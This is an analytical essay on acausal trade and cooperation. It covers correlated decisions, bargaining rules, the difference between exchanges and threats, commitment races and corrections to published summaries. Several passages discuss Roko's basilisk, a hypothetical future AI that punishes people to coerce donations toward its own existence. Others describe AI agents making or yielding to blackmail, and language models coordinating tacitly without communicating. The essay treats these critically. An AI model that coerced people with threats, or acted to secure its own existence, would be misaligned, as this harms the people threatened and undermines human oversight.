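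Oesterheld argues that this uncertainty doesn't justify promoting only our own values, because we don't know how common those are either. People on Earth already care about many different things, so nobody has much reason to assume that their own values are the most widespread. This argument is good if my choice is linked about equally to agents of every kind. If it is linked mainly to agents who share my values, I have a reason to favour those values however rare they are.

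The objection is also a serious problem for reciprocity with a particular stranger, who wants something specific in return, but less so for correlation. Under correlation, nobody makes a demand, and agents who never think about cooperation are left out of the calculation. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* makes a similar point about ECL, where the partners are agents who honestly try to cooperate, so anyone who tries to exploit the arrangement is excluded. An agent would still need to find out what the remaining partners value.

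### Whether the links could cancel

Even if the demands do not conflict, some distant agents might be less likely to cooperate when I do. Enough of them could cancel out the agents who are more likely to cooperate when I do. Oesterheld considers this unlikely. Learning that one randomly chosen agent cooperates should normally raise our estimate of how many do. An agent that reasons as I do and then does the opposite would also be odd, and evolution is unlikely to favour it.

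Negative links between agents' choices also have a mathematical limit. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. So three agents can all act alike, but they can't all act opposite to one another. To extend this to n agents, Oesterheld scores cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, then averages the covariance (a measure of how far two choices move together) over all pairs. The average can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)).

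The limit is easier to interpret in terms of d. If every agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, d is four times the covariance. An average agent's links with 999,999 others can then add up to as much as 999,999, but never to less than −1. Negative links therefore cannot be the general rule in a large population, although this does not show that the total is large or that any particular agent is average.

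### Pascal's mugging

In the problem called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises you an enormous reward in return for your wallet. You think the promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, its value multiplied by the tiny chance that the promise is real is still more than your wallet is worth. Paying therefore has the higher expected value. Since paying seems absurd, critics distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by a huge quantity, as ECL appears to do.

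Oesterheld replies that acausal cooperation resembles Pascal's mugging only in the arithmetic. If a box holds a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, any given ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains about a thousand blue balls. Similarly, if my cooperation gives each of a billion agents an independent extra 1% chance of cooperating, I can be confident that around 10 million more will cooperate, whereas the victim of a Pascal's mugging will almost certainly get nothing.

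The reply depends on the chances being largely independent. In the table, my cooperation was evidence of about 990 extra cooperators among the 990,000 who do not share my values. If the chances are independent, the actual number will almost always be between 900 and 1,080. But suppose there is a 0.1% chance that my choice is linked perfectly to all 990,000, and a 99.9% chance that it is linked to none. The expected number is still 990, so the expected value of cooperating is the same, but I will almost certainly have given up my dollar for nothing.

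Some of the uncertainty is shared in this way. If the world is small, almost none of the partners exist, and if CDT is the right theory, none of the links to them count. Defenders of ECL accept that the charge of Pascal's mugging is fair against someone who is almost certain of CDT and cooperates only because so much more would be at stake if EDT were right. But they deny that anyone should be that certain of CDT, and they don't consider a large world improbable. Someone who gives EDT and a large world a 50% chance each, and treats them as independent, should give a 25% chance to both being true. Cooperating is then still a gamble, but the chance of success is far higher than in a Pascal's mugging.

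## Checking how terms are set and kept without negotiation

In acausal trade, A and B exchange neither offers nor goods. Each agent works out alone what terms both would reach, then does its part at home, with A carving statues and B planting gardens. An account makes the bargaining mistake if it has A send an offer, B reply with a better one, and the two then deliver goods to each other.

Proponents encourage the mistake with their choice of words. Treutlein writes that agents might "negotiate and enforce a cooperative outcome via mutual simulations", and nested simulations could in principle serve as a kind of dialogue. But Treutlein's model of ECL is a bargaining model in which nobody makes an offer. A and B have to guess right the first time about what is acceptable, because they can't correct each other's guesses as people do when they haggle.

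### Choosing the same terms

The give-or-withhold game allowed only one exchange. Suppose the agents can now choose between two, and each works only if both agents follow the same plan. The garden plan is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, and the statue plan is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. If the agents follow different plans, each loses 1.

If each agent tosses its own coin to choose a plan, they match half the time. A match is worth 2 on average and a mismatch is worth −1, so each expects 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A shared rule that picks the garden plan half the time and the statue plan the other half avoids every mismatch, so each expects 2.

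A strong link between the agents doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. If A and B reason exactly alike and both conclude "follow the plan that favours me", A follows the garden plan, B follows the statue plan, and each is certain to lose 1. They need a rule that leads both to the same plan. They could base it on a fact that each can work out independently, such as whether a particular digit of pi is odd or even, but then both have to think of the same digit.

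Oesterheld uses a variation on a puzzle of Hofstadter's to show how much a shared reference point can help. Twenty people receive a letter. If exactly five of them reply, those five get $1 billion each, and otherwise nobody gets anything. If all twenty reason alike and cannot communicate, the best they can do is each reply with probability 1/4, which produces exactly five replies about 20% of the time. Now suppose each letter has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back. If everyone decides before looking that numbers 1 to 5 will reply, they succeed every time. The numbers 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12 would work equally well if everyone chose them, but nobody would expect the others to.

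The numbers 1 to 5 are a focal point, or Schelling point (after the economist Thomas Schelling), which is an option people choose because it stands out and they expect others to notice it too. Choosing a focal point can make sense even for agents whose choices are not linked, as long as each expects the others to choose it.

Language models can also coordinate without communicating. In a game in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), two players have positions on a board, and each privately assigns every disk on it to one player or the other. If they agree about a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. With eight disks, there are 256 divisions they could agree on. The model GPT-oss-120B, matched with choices recorded from human players, did about as well as a player with a cooperative strategy. But the model had learned from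 human writing, and both sides saw the same board. Distant civilisations lack this common background, and Oesterheld notes that they also can't rely on conventions such as which side of the road to drive on.

### Bargaining as a rule for dividing gains

In Treutlein's model, "bargaining" refers to a mathematical problem. Its inputs are the outcomes the agents could jointly produce and a baseline, which is what each would get if neither took the other into account. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome based on these inputs, and anyone who knows the inputs can apply it alone.

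Treutlein gives an example based on one of Armstrong's. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, in places that never come into contact. Alice gains 1 for every unit either of them spends on her goal. Bob's goal has diminishing returns in each place, so spending s units on it in one place is worth √(2s) to him. At the baseline, each spends everything on their own goal, so Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

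They can both do better, because the first few units Alice spends on Bob's goal are worth a lot to him. Suppose each of them spends s on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's. Alice then gets 15 − 2s and Bob gets 2√(2s). Both are better off than at the baseline for any s between 1.25 and 2.5. Almost all of the gain goes to Alice when s is near 1.25 and to Bob when s is near 2.5.

The Nash bargaining solution picks the outcome with the largest product of gains over the baseline. Here the product is

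(5 − 2s) × (2√(2s) − √10)

This is largest when s is about 1.85, which gives Alice 11.31 and Bob 3.84. In the two-plan game with a baseline of zero, the product is 3 for either plan and 4 for an even lottery between them, so the lottery is best under the rule.

Another rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. For Alice and Bob, this sets s at about 2.02, which is slightly better for Bob. Treutlein prefers the Nash solution, partly because the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can treat two agents with the same goal as one agent when they share a surplus with a third.

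Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution could be a focal point because it follows from a few simple requirements. The solution must leave nobody below the baseline, waste no possible gain, treat the agents alike, and not depend on the units in which each measures value. The outcome must also stay the same if options other than the selected one become unavailable. Economists have already found this solution, which is some evidence that other reasoners would find it too. Models of real haggling also support it. If two players take turns making offers, with a small chance after each offer that talks break down, the result approaches the Nash solution as that chance shrinks. Treutlein hopes that acausal bargaining would give similar results, but judges it only psychologically plausible that others would choose the same rule, and does not prove it.

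The theory of linked choices does not determine the terms by itself. Treutlein proves that any outcome that is better than the baseline for everyone can be an equilibrium, meaning that under some consistent set of beliefs about how the agents' choices are linked, each agent does best by playing its part. Every s between 1.25 and 2.5 qualifies. Alice also can't settle her beliefs about Bob first and then choose, because Bob's choice depends on what he expects of her.

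### One weighted sum for everyone

Oesterheld proposes that every cooperating agent act in its own region to maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. In the example, Alice and Bob reach the Nash terms if each maximises Alice's value plus 1.92 times Bob's.

Treutlein proves that if the trade-offs are smooth, agents who use different weights always waste some of the possible gains. Suppose Alice acts on the terms in the range that favour her most (s = 1.25) and Bob on those that favour him most (s = 2.5). Alice then gains 1.25 and Bob 0.65. Both would have gained more if they had used the Nash terms, under which Alice gains 1.31 and Bob 0.68.

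But unlike in the game with two plans, they lose very little, because what Alice does for Bob is worth the same to him whatever he does himself. Oesterheld expects this to be mostly true of agents who care about distant places. An exception would be an agent that wants a certain theorem to be proved somewhere and doesn't value duplicate proofs. Unless its allies coordinate, they may all work on the proof or all leave it to someone else. Finnveden allows for both situations in *Asymmetric ECL*, where a shared policy should divide the gains fairly and should either be a natural point to coordinate on or still work if other agents arrive at somewhat different policies.

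Choosing the weights is hard because multiplying all of an agent's values by 100 doesn't change what it wants, but makes it count for 100 times as much in an unweighted sum. One remedy is to rescale each agent's values so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. Oesterheld objects that this would leave a millionaire worse off for compromising with a beggar, since half of the millionaire's money would go to the beggar's wishes and the millionaire would get little in return. Another remedy is to give everyone's values the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. In Treutlein's example with two agents, this puts one agent 1 below its baseline and the other 3 above, so the first has no reason to take part.

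Oesterheld prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain, but admits that this is not yet a precise rule. Sometimes no weights produce equal gains. Suppose three players have cakes of two flavours, and each values every slice of a given flavour equally. Maximising a weighted sum of their values gives all of each flavour to the player with the highest weighted value for it. Barring exact ties, at least one player gets no cake, even though other ways of sharing would benefit all three.

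Oesterheld thinks that ordinary intuitions about fairness might capture many of the gains in practice. If a resource is only mildly useful to me but very valuable to others, I should leave it to them. And if cooperators are evenly divided over some issue, both sides should stop spending on it and fund something they all value.

### Backing out

No court can enforce an acausal trade, and the agents can neither retaliate nor damage each other's reputation. *Acausal trade* considers the objection that an agent could therefore commit to cooperating and then back out at the last moment, once the other has committed. It replies that a sufficiently intelligent partner would also predict that the agent would back out.

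The objection seems to imagine that A waits for B to comply and then cheats, but A never sees B comply. For A, planning to give and then backing out is just a way of withholding. If B predicts A's final act correctly 80% of the time, A expects 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4 from giving and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 from backing out. (A defender of CDT will still answer with the dominance argument, that backing out saves 1 whatever B has predicted.)

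The reply works only if B predicts A accurately enough. If B's accuracy is below two thirds, A should back out. B must also be good at predicting last-minute changes of mind. Suppose B gives with probability 0.9 to an agent that seems to be planning to give, but withholds if it foresees that the agent will back out. A expects 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 from keeping to the terms. If B foresees only 30% of such reversals, A expects 3 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.89 from backing out. B has to foresee more than 37% of them for A to do better by keeping to the terms. If B realises that it can't, it has no reason to give, and no trade takes place.

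When the link between agents comes from similar reasoning, no one needs to catch cheats. If I look for a way to enjoy the benefits without doing my part, that is evidence that agents who think like me are looking for one too. Oesterheld concludes that there is no way to "game the system". In everyday cooperation, people can benefit from looking generous, and they get no reward for a kindness that nobody notices. Here, appearances don't matter because nobody is watching, and if I make a half-hearted effort, that is evidence that similar agents are doing the same.

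This argument also depends on the strength of the link. If most of the agents I help don't reason as I do, my cheating is little evidence of what they will do, and my honesty doesn't protect me from them. Buhler warns in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* that agents who cooperate because of weak links are more likely to be exploited than to gain.

An agent may also want to back out because it has learned something. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two agents are about to get control of a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. Agent 1 values a strawberry cake at 2 and a vanilla cake at 1, and Agent 2 has the opposite tastes. Each can send 1 cake to itself or 1.2 cakes to the other. Suppose both follow the rule of sending all cake to whoever likes the flavour more. If the flavours are equally likely, each agent's expected value is 0.5 × 2.2 × 2 =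 2.2, compared with 1.5 if each sends cake only to itself.

Then they learn that the machine makes vanilla. Agent 1 now gets nothing by keeping to the rule and 1 by serving itself. An agent that would break the rule now can't expect the 2.2, because its partner reasons the same way and would break the rule if the machine made strawberry. Updateless agents keep to the rule because it looked best before they knew the flavour.

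### Circles, ladders and breakaway groups

Acausal trade doesn't have to be one to one either, as the case of Alice, Bob and Charlie showed. In a similar example in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, the three agents don't have the same actions to choose from. One of them must either clap her hands or do nothing. All three can think of their choice as one between giving money and keeping it, so her decision is still evidence about theirs.

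Oesterheld's version, under the heading "No reciprocity needed", has six people in a circle. Each can give $5 to the next person or keep $2. If everyone gives, each gets $5, and if everyone keeps, each gets $2. The only correlation that matters to me is with the person before me, who can give me the $5. If the chance that they give is 80% when I give and 20% when I keep, d is 0.6. Giving then raises what I expect to receive by $3, more than the $2 I give up.

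Ordinary reciprocity would work less reliably here. If the six played repeatedly and each copied the person before them, my generosity would have to pass through five other people before it came back to me. Even if each passed it on 90% of the time, it would return only about 59% of the time, whereas the size of the circle doesn't matter when choices are linked.

The same reasoning can also work when many people stand in a line and each can help only the next. A person who doesn't know their position probably has someone before them, so they have the same reason to give as in the circle. But if everyone knows their position, the first person has nothing to gain by giving. The second can foresee this and also keeps the money, and so on down the line, unless they are updateless.

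*Acausal trade* states that the weaker side must be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger, which is true of a deal between two particular agents. But in a circle or line of civilisations, a powerful one could have a reason to help another that can do nothing for it, because helping is evidence that still more powerful civilisations will spare or help it in turn.

Having more participants also creates new problems. Treutlein describes three agents with a baseline of 3 each, one of whom can do little for the other two. The Nash solution gives the two useful agents 4.33 each and the third 5.67. But the useful pair could get 5 each by ignoring the third, and each can work this out alone, without meeting the other. Whether any division is safe from such breakaways depends on what a group that leaves expects the remaining agents to do. Suppose that each agent's actions add to everyone's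 value independently of what the others do. Treutlein proves that at least one division is then safe if the group expects the remaining agents to choose the efficient compromises that are worst for the group. If it expects them to go back to serving their own goals, there may be no safe division. In this example, one safe division gives the pair 5 each and leaves the third with its baseline of 3.

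An agent can safely exclude those who don't cooperate on this basis at all, but excluding others can be risky. Oesterheld argues that if an agent looks for narrower rules that happen to favour it, that is evidence that others are looking for rules that exclude it.

### Shared norms

Critch thinks norms that many civilisations would accept matter more than deals between pairs of them. In Critch's picture, civilisations form a society as well as an economy. Each has some influence on what that society values or tolerates, and can refuse certain kinds of trade, as in an embargo. Norms can help settle terms because common behaviour is a focal point for what everyone should do, and what everyone should do tends to become common.

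Critch expects norms about respecting boundaries to be especially widespread. A boundary might be a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence, a firewall or a national border, and respecting it means getting consent before crossing it. Under such a norm, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. A norm of copying each season's fashions would be much less likely to spread widely. An agent may accept a norm because others would accept it by the same reasoning. Critch compares this, which may seem circular, to the reasoning in Payor's lemma.

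Critch only sketches the case for boundaries in particular and leaves the full argument for later. A norm of consent also doesn't determine how many statues A should carve, so it can't replace a rule for dividing gains. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* suspects that the more powerful a being is, the less interest it has in cooperating, although it may be unsure how its power compares with others'. Critch also points out that humans often treat each other badly despite having norms, and doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and obey them.

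For these reasons, some people prefer the word "coordination" to "trade". A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that acausal trade is really about agents in different places jointly deciding what to do and each carrying out its part of a shared policy. Laws and social norms do something similar for people who can communicate. Another commenter defines trade as one party's action causing the other to reciprocate, which would make "acausal trade" a contradiction.

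"Coordination" describes what the agents do better than "trade" does, since it doesn't suggest offers, deliveries or only two parties. But it leaves out that the agents want different things and that each gives something up for the others. For example, drivers coordinate by all keeping to the same side of the road, but none of them gives anything up.

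## Telling an exchange from a threat

Some accounts describe acausal trade as a way for a distant agent to frighten people into obeying it, and give a thought experiment called Roko's basilisk as the standard example. This confuses trade with acausal blackmail, in which B plans to harm A unless A does what B wants, and relies on A to work this out without any message from B. ("Extortion" would be a better word, since nobody threatens to reveal a secret, but most writers on the subject say "blackmail".)

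### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko imagined a future superintelligent AI that acts on humanity's considered wishes. Roko suggested that it might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about existential risks (dangers that could destroy humanity) but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, which would make the AI more likely to exist. Roko thought it would mainly target people who had considered this argument, because they could best predict what it would do. The argument is called Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument was supposed to put people in danger.

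According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Roko's basilisk*, Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons like this. Retellings often miss that conclusion. Editors of the website RationalWiki thought the argument was meant to promote AI research that Roko was in fact criticising. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* presents the argument as a dilemma about whether to help create such an AI, with eternal punishment as a possible result of not helping.

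Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. Other users had mostly rejected the argument, but the ban stopped them from explaining why, and outsiders took it as a sign that the forum believed Roko. In 2014, the magazine Slate ran an article titled "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Many readers first encountered acausal reasoning through stories like this. Yudkowsky later said that the original scenario was obviously wrong, and that he had deleted the post because he feared some unknown variant might work.

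Even in his angry first reply, Yudkowsky distinguished trade from blackmail, describing an "obvious equilibrium" in which people "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail".

Exchanges and threats do have something in common, since according to LessWrong, an agent that can commit to keeping a promise after it stops being worthwhile can also commit to carrying out a costly threat. But the basilisk isn't a pure case of acausal blackmail, because there is causal contact in one direction. Donations would help cause the AI to exist, and the AI could later look up who had given.

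### Comparing each result with the baseline

Comparing what each agent gets with its baseline distinguishes an exchange from a threat. The baseline is what the agent would get if neither took the other into account. In the give-or-withhold game, both baselines are 0. Now suppose B can also do something in its own region, such as tearing up wild gardens, that lowers A's payoff by 5 and B's by 1. B plans to do this unless A carves statues, and offers nothing in return.

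| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Exchange | 2 | 2 |
| Threat, A obeys | −1 | 3 |
| Threat, A refuses and B carries it out | −5 | −1 |

The exchange leaves both agents above their baselines, while the threat leaves A below its baseline even if A does everything B wants. B's gain can't make up for this, since the test requires each agent to benefit. An agent that turns down an exchange stays at its baseline, but one that refuses a threat may end up far below it.

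Obeying a threat requires a weaker link than trading does. Let e be the chance that B punishes A for refusing, minus the chance that B punishes A even if A obeys. If B is certain to exist, A loses 1 by obeying but avoids an average loss of 5e, so obeying looks better once e exceeds one fifth. The exchange required a link of more than one third. This may be why some people who find acausal trade unconvincing still find the basilisk frightening. But e depends on B's willingness to punish, and B has little reason to punish.

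### What a threat needs

Suppose A obeys with probability y, and B punishes every refusal. B's expected payoff is then 3y − (1 − y), or 4y − 1. This is better than the baseline only if A obeys more than a quarter of the time. If B could instead make the exchange, which is worth 2 to B, threatening is better only if A obeys more than three quarters of the time.

B would do better still if A believed the threat and B never had to carry it out. Once A has refused, punishing A leaves B worse off by 1 and gains it nothing. Commenters raised this objection to Roko's post in 2010, and it is decisive if B follows CDT, since punishing A now can't cause A to have obeyed. Under other decision theories, B might still punish refusals if its willingness to punish is linked to A's obedience.

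That link has to be strong enough to make a real threat better than a bluff. Let y₁ be the chance that A obeys if B would really punish a refusal, and y₀ the chance that A obeys if B is bluffing. A real threat is better for B only if

4y₁ − 1 > 3y₀

If A obeys bluffers 40% of the time, a real threat is better for the threatener than a bluff only if A obeys real threateners more than 55% of the time. If A can't tell them apart, it obeys both equally often, and bluffing is better unless A always obeys. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2014, adding that nobody on Earth knew enough about a future AI to get themselves blackmailed even if they tried.

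A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post by the LessWrong moderator Raemon, asked why torture couldn't be worthwhile for the AI even if it made people only slightly more likely to cooperate. It could be, if the AI had enough to gain. If A's obedience were worth 3,000 to B instead of 3, raising the chance of obedience from 40% to 40.02% would be about enough to justify the punishments. So the argument that the AI would lose more than it gains by punishing people is incomplete when its own existence is at stake. The argument from knowledge is stronger. If people's vague idea of a future AI would be the same whether or not it punishes anyone, then y₁ equals y₀, and the AI gains nothing by punishing people, however much it values their obedience.

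A threat works only if the target thinks about the threatener, understands the demand and expects punishment for refusing. An exchange between agents who reason alike needs much less knowledge than a threat does. Trading partners also have a reason to make themselves predictable and to learn about each other, while the target of a threat has a reason to avoid both. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would go to such trouble just to give a blackmailer an incentive to carry out its threats.

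Similarity can also count against making threats. If B's decision to threaten A is evidence that agents who reason like B will threaten B, then B has a reason not to threaten A.

### Refusing as a policy

If B can predict A's policy, A can avoid threats by having a policy of refusing them. B would lose 1 if it threatened A and carried out the punishment, and would gain nothing by bluffing, so it has no reason to threaten A. A then stays at 0 instead of falling to −1. But if A also refused exchanges, both agents would get 0 instead of 2. LessWrong therefore recommends credibly committing in advance to keep trade agreements and never give in to blackmail.

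Whether refusing is best depends on who is making the threats. Suppose some threateners are selective and target only agents they expect to obey, while others are indiscriminate and punish every refusal, expected or not. If A's policy is to obey, it loses 1 whenever it meets either kind. If its policy is to refuse, it loses nothing to selective threateners and 5 to each indiscriminate one. Refusing is therefore better only if fewer than one in five threateners are indiscriminate. A policy of refusing also can't deter a threatener that can't predict it.

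Even if refusing is the best policy, it may not be rational to refuse once a threat has arrived. Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that being irrational is sometimes an advantage, and gives blackmail as an example. On this view, it's good to be known as someone who would refuse, but that doesn't make refusing rational.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue against this view with a case they call Counterfactual Blackmail. A researcher can read an AI agent's source code and predict perfectly what it will do. The researcher has written a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million, and the agent can stop it by paying $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, an agent following causal decision theory pays, because losing $100 million is better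 than losing $150 million or more. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent had a policy of refusing to pay, the researcher would foresee that too and would not release it.

An agent following CDT may not adopt this policy in advance, even when it can. In a variant called Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code, but the agent can modify itself before the researcher decides. If the agent would modify itself to refuse, the researcher would predict this from the original code and leave it alone. But a CDT agent treats that prediction as independent of what it does now. If it is sure the researcher will release the virus anyway, it would pay up to about $49 million to avoid the modification, because the modification would stop it from paying $100 million to save $150 million.

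These cases involve causal contact, because the virus reaches the agent and paying stops it. If B is too far away for A to affect, obeying can't stop B from carrying out the threat, so an agent following CDT sets e to zero and ignores the threat. CDT protects an agent from purely acausal blackmail, but also makes it turn down acausal trade.

### Evidential Blackmail

EDT can lead an agent to pay even when nobody is threatening to do anything. In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem, an AI agent that invests in shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal has happened and predicts perfectly whether the agent would pay $100 million if asked. The researcher sends a message asking for the money in either of two cases:

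- There is no scandal, and the agent would pay.
- There is a scandal, and the agent would refuse.

The agent learns all this from the message, but not which case applies. Under EDT, the agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, but if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so it pays. Under CDT, the agent refuses, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

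The average losses under each policy, in millions of dollars, show how badly EDT does here:

- Always pay: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2
- Always refuse: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

An agent that would pay receives the message whenever there is no scandal, which is almost always. It then pays for good news that would have been true anyway. An agent that would refuse loses no more on average than if the researcher had never existed. The researcher doesn't cause or prevent any scandal, so the message isn't a threat in the usual sense, but an agent that pays ends up much worse off than it would have been without the researcher.

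This is a problem for anyone who defends acausal trade by appealing to EDT, because both arguments treat one's own choice as evidence about something it doesn't affect. Updatelessness can separate the two arguments. An agent that chooses its policy before any message arrives will refuse, because refusing loses $0.6 million on average and giving in loses $100.2 million. The same method can favour acausal trade when the link between the agents' choices is strong enough.

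### Where the baseline lies

An agent that accepts exchanges and refuses threats must be able to tell them apart, and the difference depends on the baseline. Suppose B's quarrying destroys gardens worth 5 to A, and B will stop if A carves statues worth 3 to B, at a cost of 1 to A. If B would have quarried anyway, for a profit of 1, the baseline is −5 for A and 1 for B. The deal leaves A at −1 and B at 3, so both gain. But if B makes a loss on the quarry and would dig only to put pressure on A, the baseline is 0 for each. The same deal then leaves A at −1, below its baseline, so B is making a threat.

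One proposal sets the baseline at what B would do if it didn't think A could respond to incentives. This fits the quarry case, but gives B a reason to change itself. If B makes itself enjoy quarrying, it will quarry regardless of what A does, and its threat will look like an offer. To prevent this, the baseline would have to be what B would have done before it changed itself. A would have to guess what that was, because it has no contact with B and can't examine B's history.

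People often rely on norms to tell an exchange from a threat. If a stranger demands $1,000 to rescue a drowning child, most people would call it extortion, even though the child would also drown if the stranger weren't there. They are comparing the demand with what a decent person would do. When firefighters strike, the union and the city can each accuse the other of endangering the public, because they disagree about what counts as normal. Distant civilisations may share no norms that could settle such disputes. According to LessWrong, nobody has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail.

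### Who commits first

Even if two agents agree on the baseline, each may try to commit to favourable terms before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019) calls this the commitment races problem. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one of them visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. But if both do it at the same time, they crash.

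*The Commitment Races problem* describes agents who care only about the consequences of their actions as both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to threats they believe. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to. The race depends on the order in which each agent learns about the other and makes its own commitments, not on clock time, so agents who never meet can still be in one. They have an incentive to commit early, when they know least about the consequences.

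Agents that only want to resist bullying can also end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard. The two rules gave nearly the same terms for Alice and Bob in Treutlein's example, but each AI could still see the other's idea of a fair deal as bullying. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, but thinks solving bargaining might matter even more than giving AI systems the right values.

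Yudkowsky replies that such races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to a commitment. Suppose two people must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing, and one demands $6 when the other thinks $5 is fair. In the second person's place, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than $5 on average, so committing to it early gains nothing. The responder also loses money, expecting about $3.33 instead of the $4 they would get by always accepting. But a slightly excessive demand leads to only a small chance of no deal, so two agents with similar ideas of fairness could still trade most of the time.

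Others are less sure that there is a solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, originally argued that an agent can easily resist acausal influence by not simulating the other agent until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". The author still thought the proposal might work, but only to stop a small conflict between commitments from escalating into disaster.

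### Whether the idea is dangerous to think about

An information hazard is information that can harm the people who learn it. The basilisk would be one if thinking about a distant blackmailer gave the blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats. Critch believes no powerful information hazard about acausal trade survives "clear and circumspect reasoning". Some people have told Critch that thinking about the subject harmed the mental health of people they know. Critch attributes the harm mostly to poor framing, especially a preoccupation with the worst possible deals.

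In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Raemon reports that about once a month the forum's moderators hear from a new user who is worried about the basilisk or something similar. Explanations rarely help for long, because the person thinks of another edge case. Raemon is fairly confident that such threats don't work on humans, because a human brain can't simulate an AI in nearly enough detail to make a specific, conditional deal with it. Raemon also knows around a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't worried about extortion. The post suggests that anxious readers turn to exercise, friends or a therapist instead of further arguments.

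One commenter agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AI systems probably doesn't work, but worried that the argument from human limitations would no longer apply once advanced AI exists, whether or not the AI shared our values. Another reader found Critch's account more frightening than the usual story. If agents can deal with each other through general arguments instead of detailed simulations, being unable to run a simulation offers less protection. Critch's account does weaken that reassurance, but a general argument still has to link the target's choice to what the threatener would actually do.

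A commenter on Critch's essay asked whether other researchers agreed that public discussion of the subject did more good than harm. Yudkowsky, for one, thinks that experts should never discuss real information hazards in public, even to explain why an idea fails, because someone might repair it. In 2014, he said there were further obstacles to the basilisk but kept them private in case the published argument had a flaw. If other experts do the same, the lack of a convincing public version of the threat is weaker evidence that none exists.

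## Correcting published summaries line by line

Most published accounts of acausal trade get something important right, and their errors are often confined to a phrase. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Acausal trade* defines it as cooperation between two agents with no causal contact who both gain by "predicting what the other wants and doing it". This passes all five checks, but leaves out the link between the agents' choices. If A and B are both so kind that they would give regardless of what they expected of each other, they fit the definition, even though d is zero and their giving is charity. LessWrong's wiki entry of the same title opens with almost the same words. Both definitions would be fixed by adding that the agents do what the other wants because each expects the other's choice to be linked to its own.

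### Signals, time machines and apples

*Acausal trade*, an explainer on the website CodeSOTA, describes coordination through "shared reasoning patterns that transcend causality". This fails the check for backward causation, because each agent's choice has only ordinary, local causes. An accurate version would read, "Agents can coordinate without communicating if each one's choice is evidence of the other's, even though neither choice causes the other."

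The explainer rightly distinguishes a signal between two agents from a correlation that arises because they run the same computation. But it leaves out correlations that come from a common cause, such as the style of reasoning that A and B shared in the earlier example.

The Conversation describes the predictor in Newcomb's problem as "someone with a time machine, or a supercomputer, say". These are two different problems, and only the supercomputer version resembles acausal trade. If the predictor sees the choice and then travels back to fill the box, the choice causes the money to be there, and even an agent following CDT takes only one box. A supercomputer makes its prediction beforehand, so the choice has no effect on the money, and CDT and EDT lead to different choices.

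The article also says the paradox depends on whether the player "believes the supercomputer is infallible". But with $1,000 and $1,000,000 in the boxes, EDT recommends one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and CDT recommends both boxes even if the predictor is never wrong. A corrected sentence would be: "The predictor fills the boxes before the player chooses, so the choice is evidence about the money but does not affect it."

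*Who's afraid of acausal trades* has a subtler problem with causation. In its first example, a trusted friend tells you that if you put an apple in a certain machine, the machine will send $50 to a charity you like. In the second, a student places an apple in a particular spot, hoping that an ancient civilisation's descendants will send $50 to the student's preferred charity. The student never meets these descendants or finds out whether they pay.

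But being unable to verify a payment does not make a trade acausal. Someone who posts a cheque abroad and never hears back has still caused the money to arrive. In the apple examples, suppose an outsider tosses a coin to decide whether the apple is put in place. The machine still pays whenever there is an apple, and so do the descendants if they check the spot, as one commenter assumed they would. An agent following CDT would therefore place the apple too. If the apple is worth $1 to the student and there is a 10% chance that the descendants exist and check, placing it earns the charity $5 on average.

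Two changes would make the example acausal in both directions. The descendants must never learn whether the apple is there, and must donate only if they predict the student will place it. The charity must also be somewhere the student can never visit or hear from. The corrected sentence would read, "The student places an apple that nobody will look for, because distant descendants may fund a good cause where they live if they predict the student will place it."

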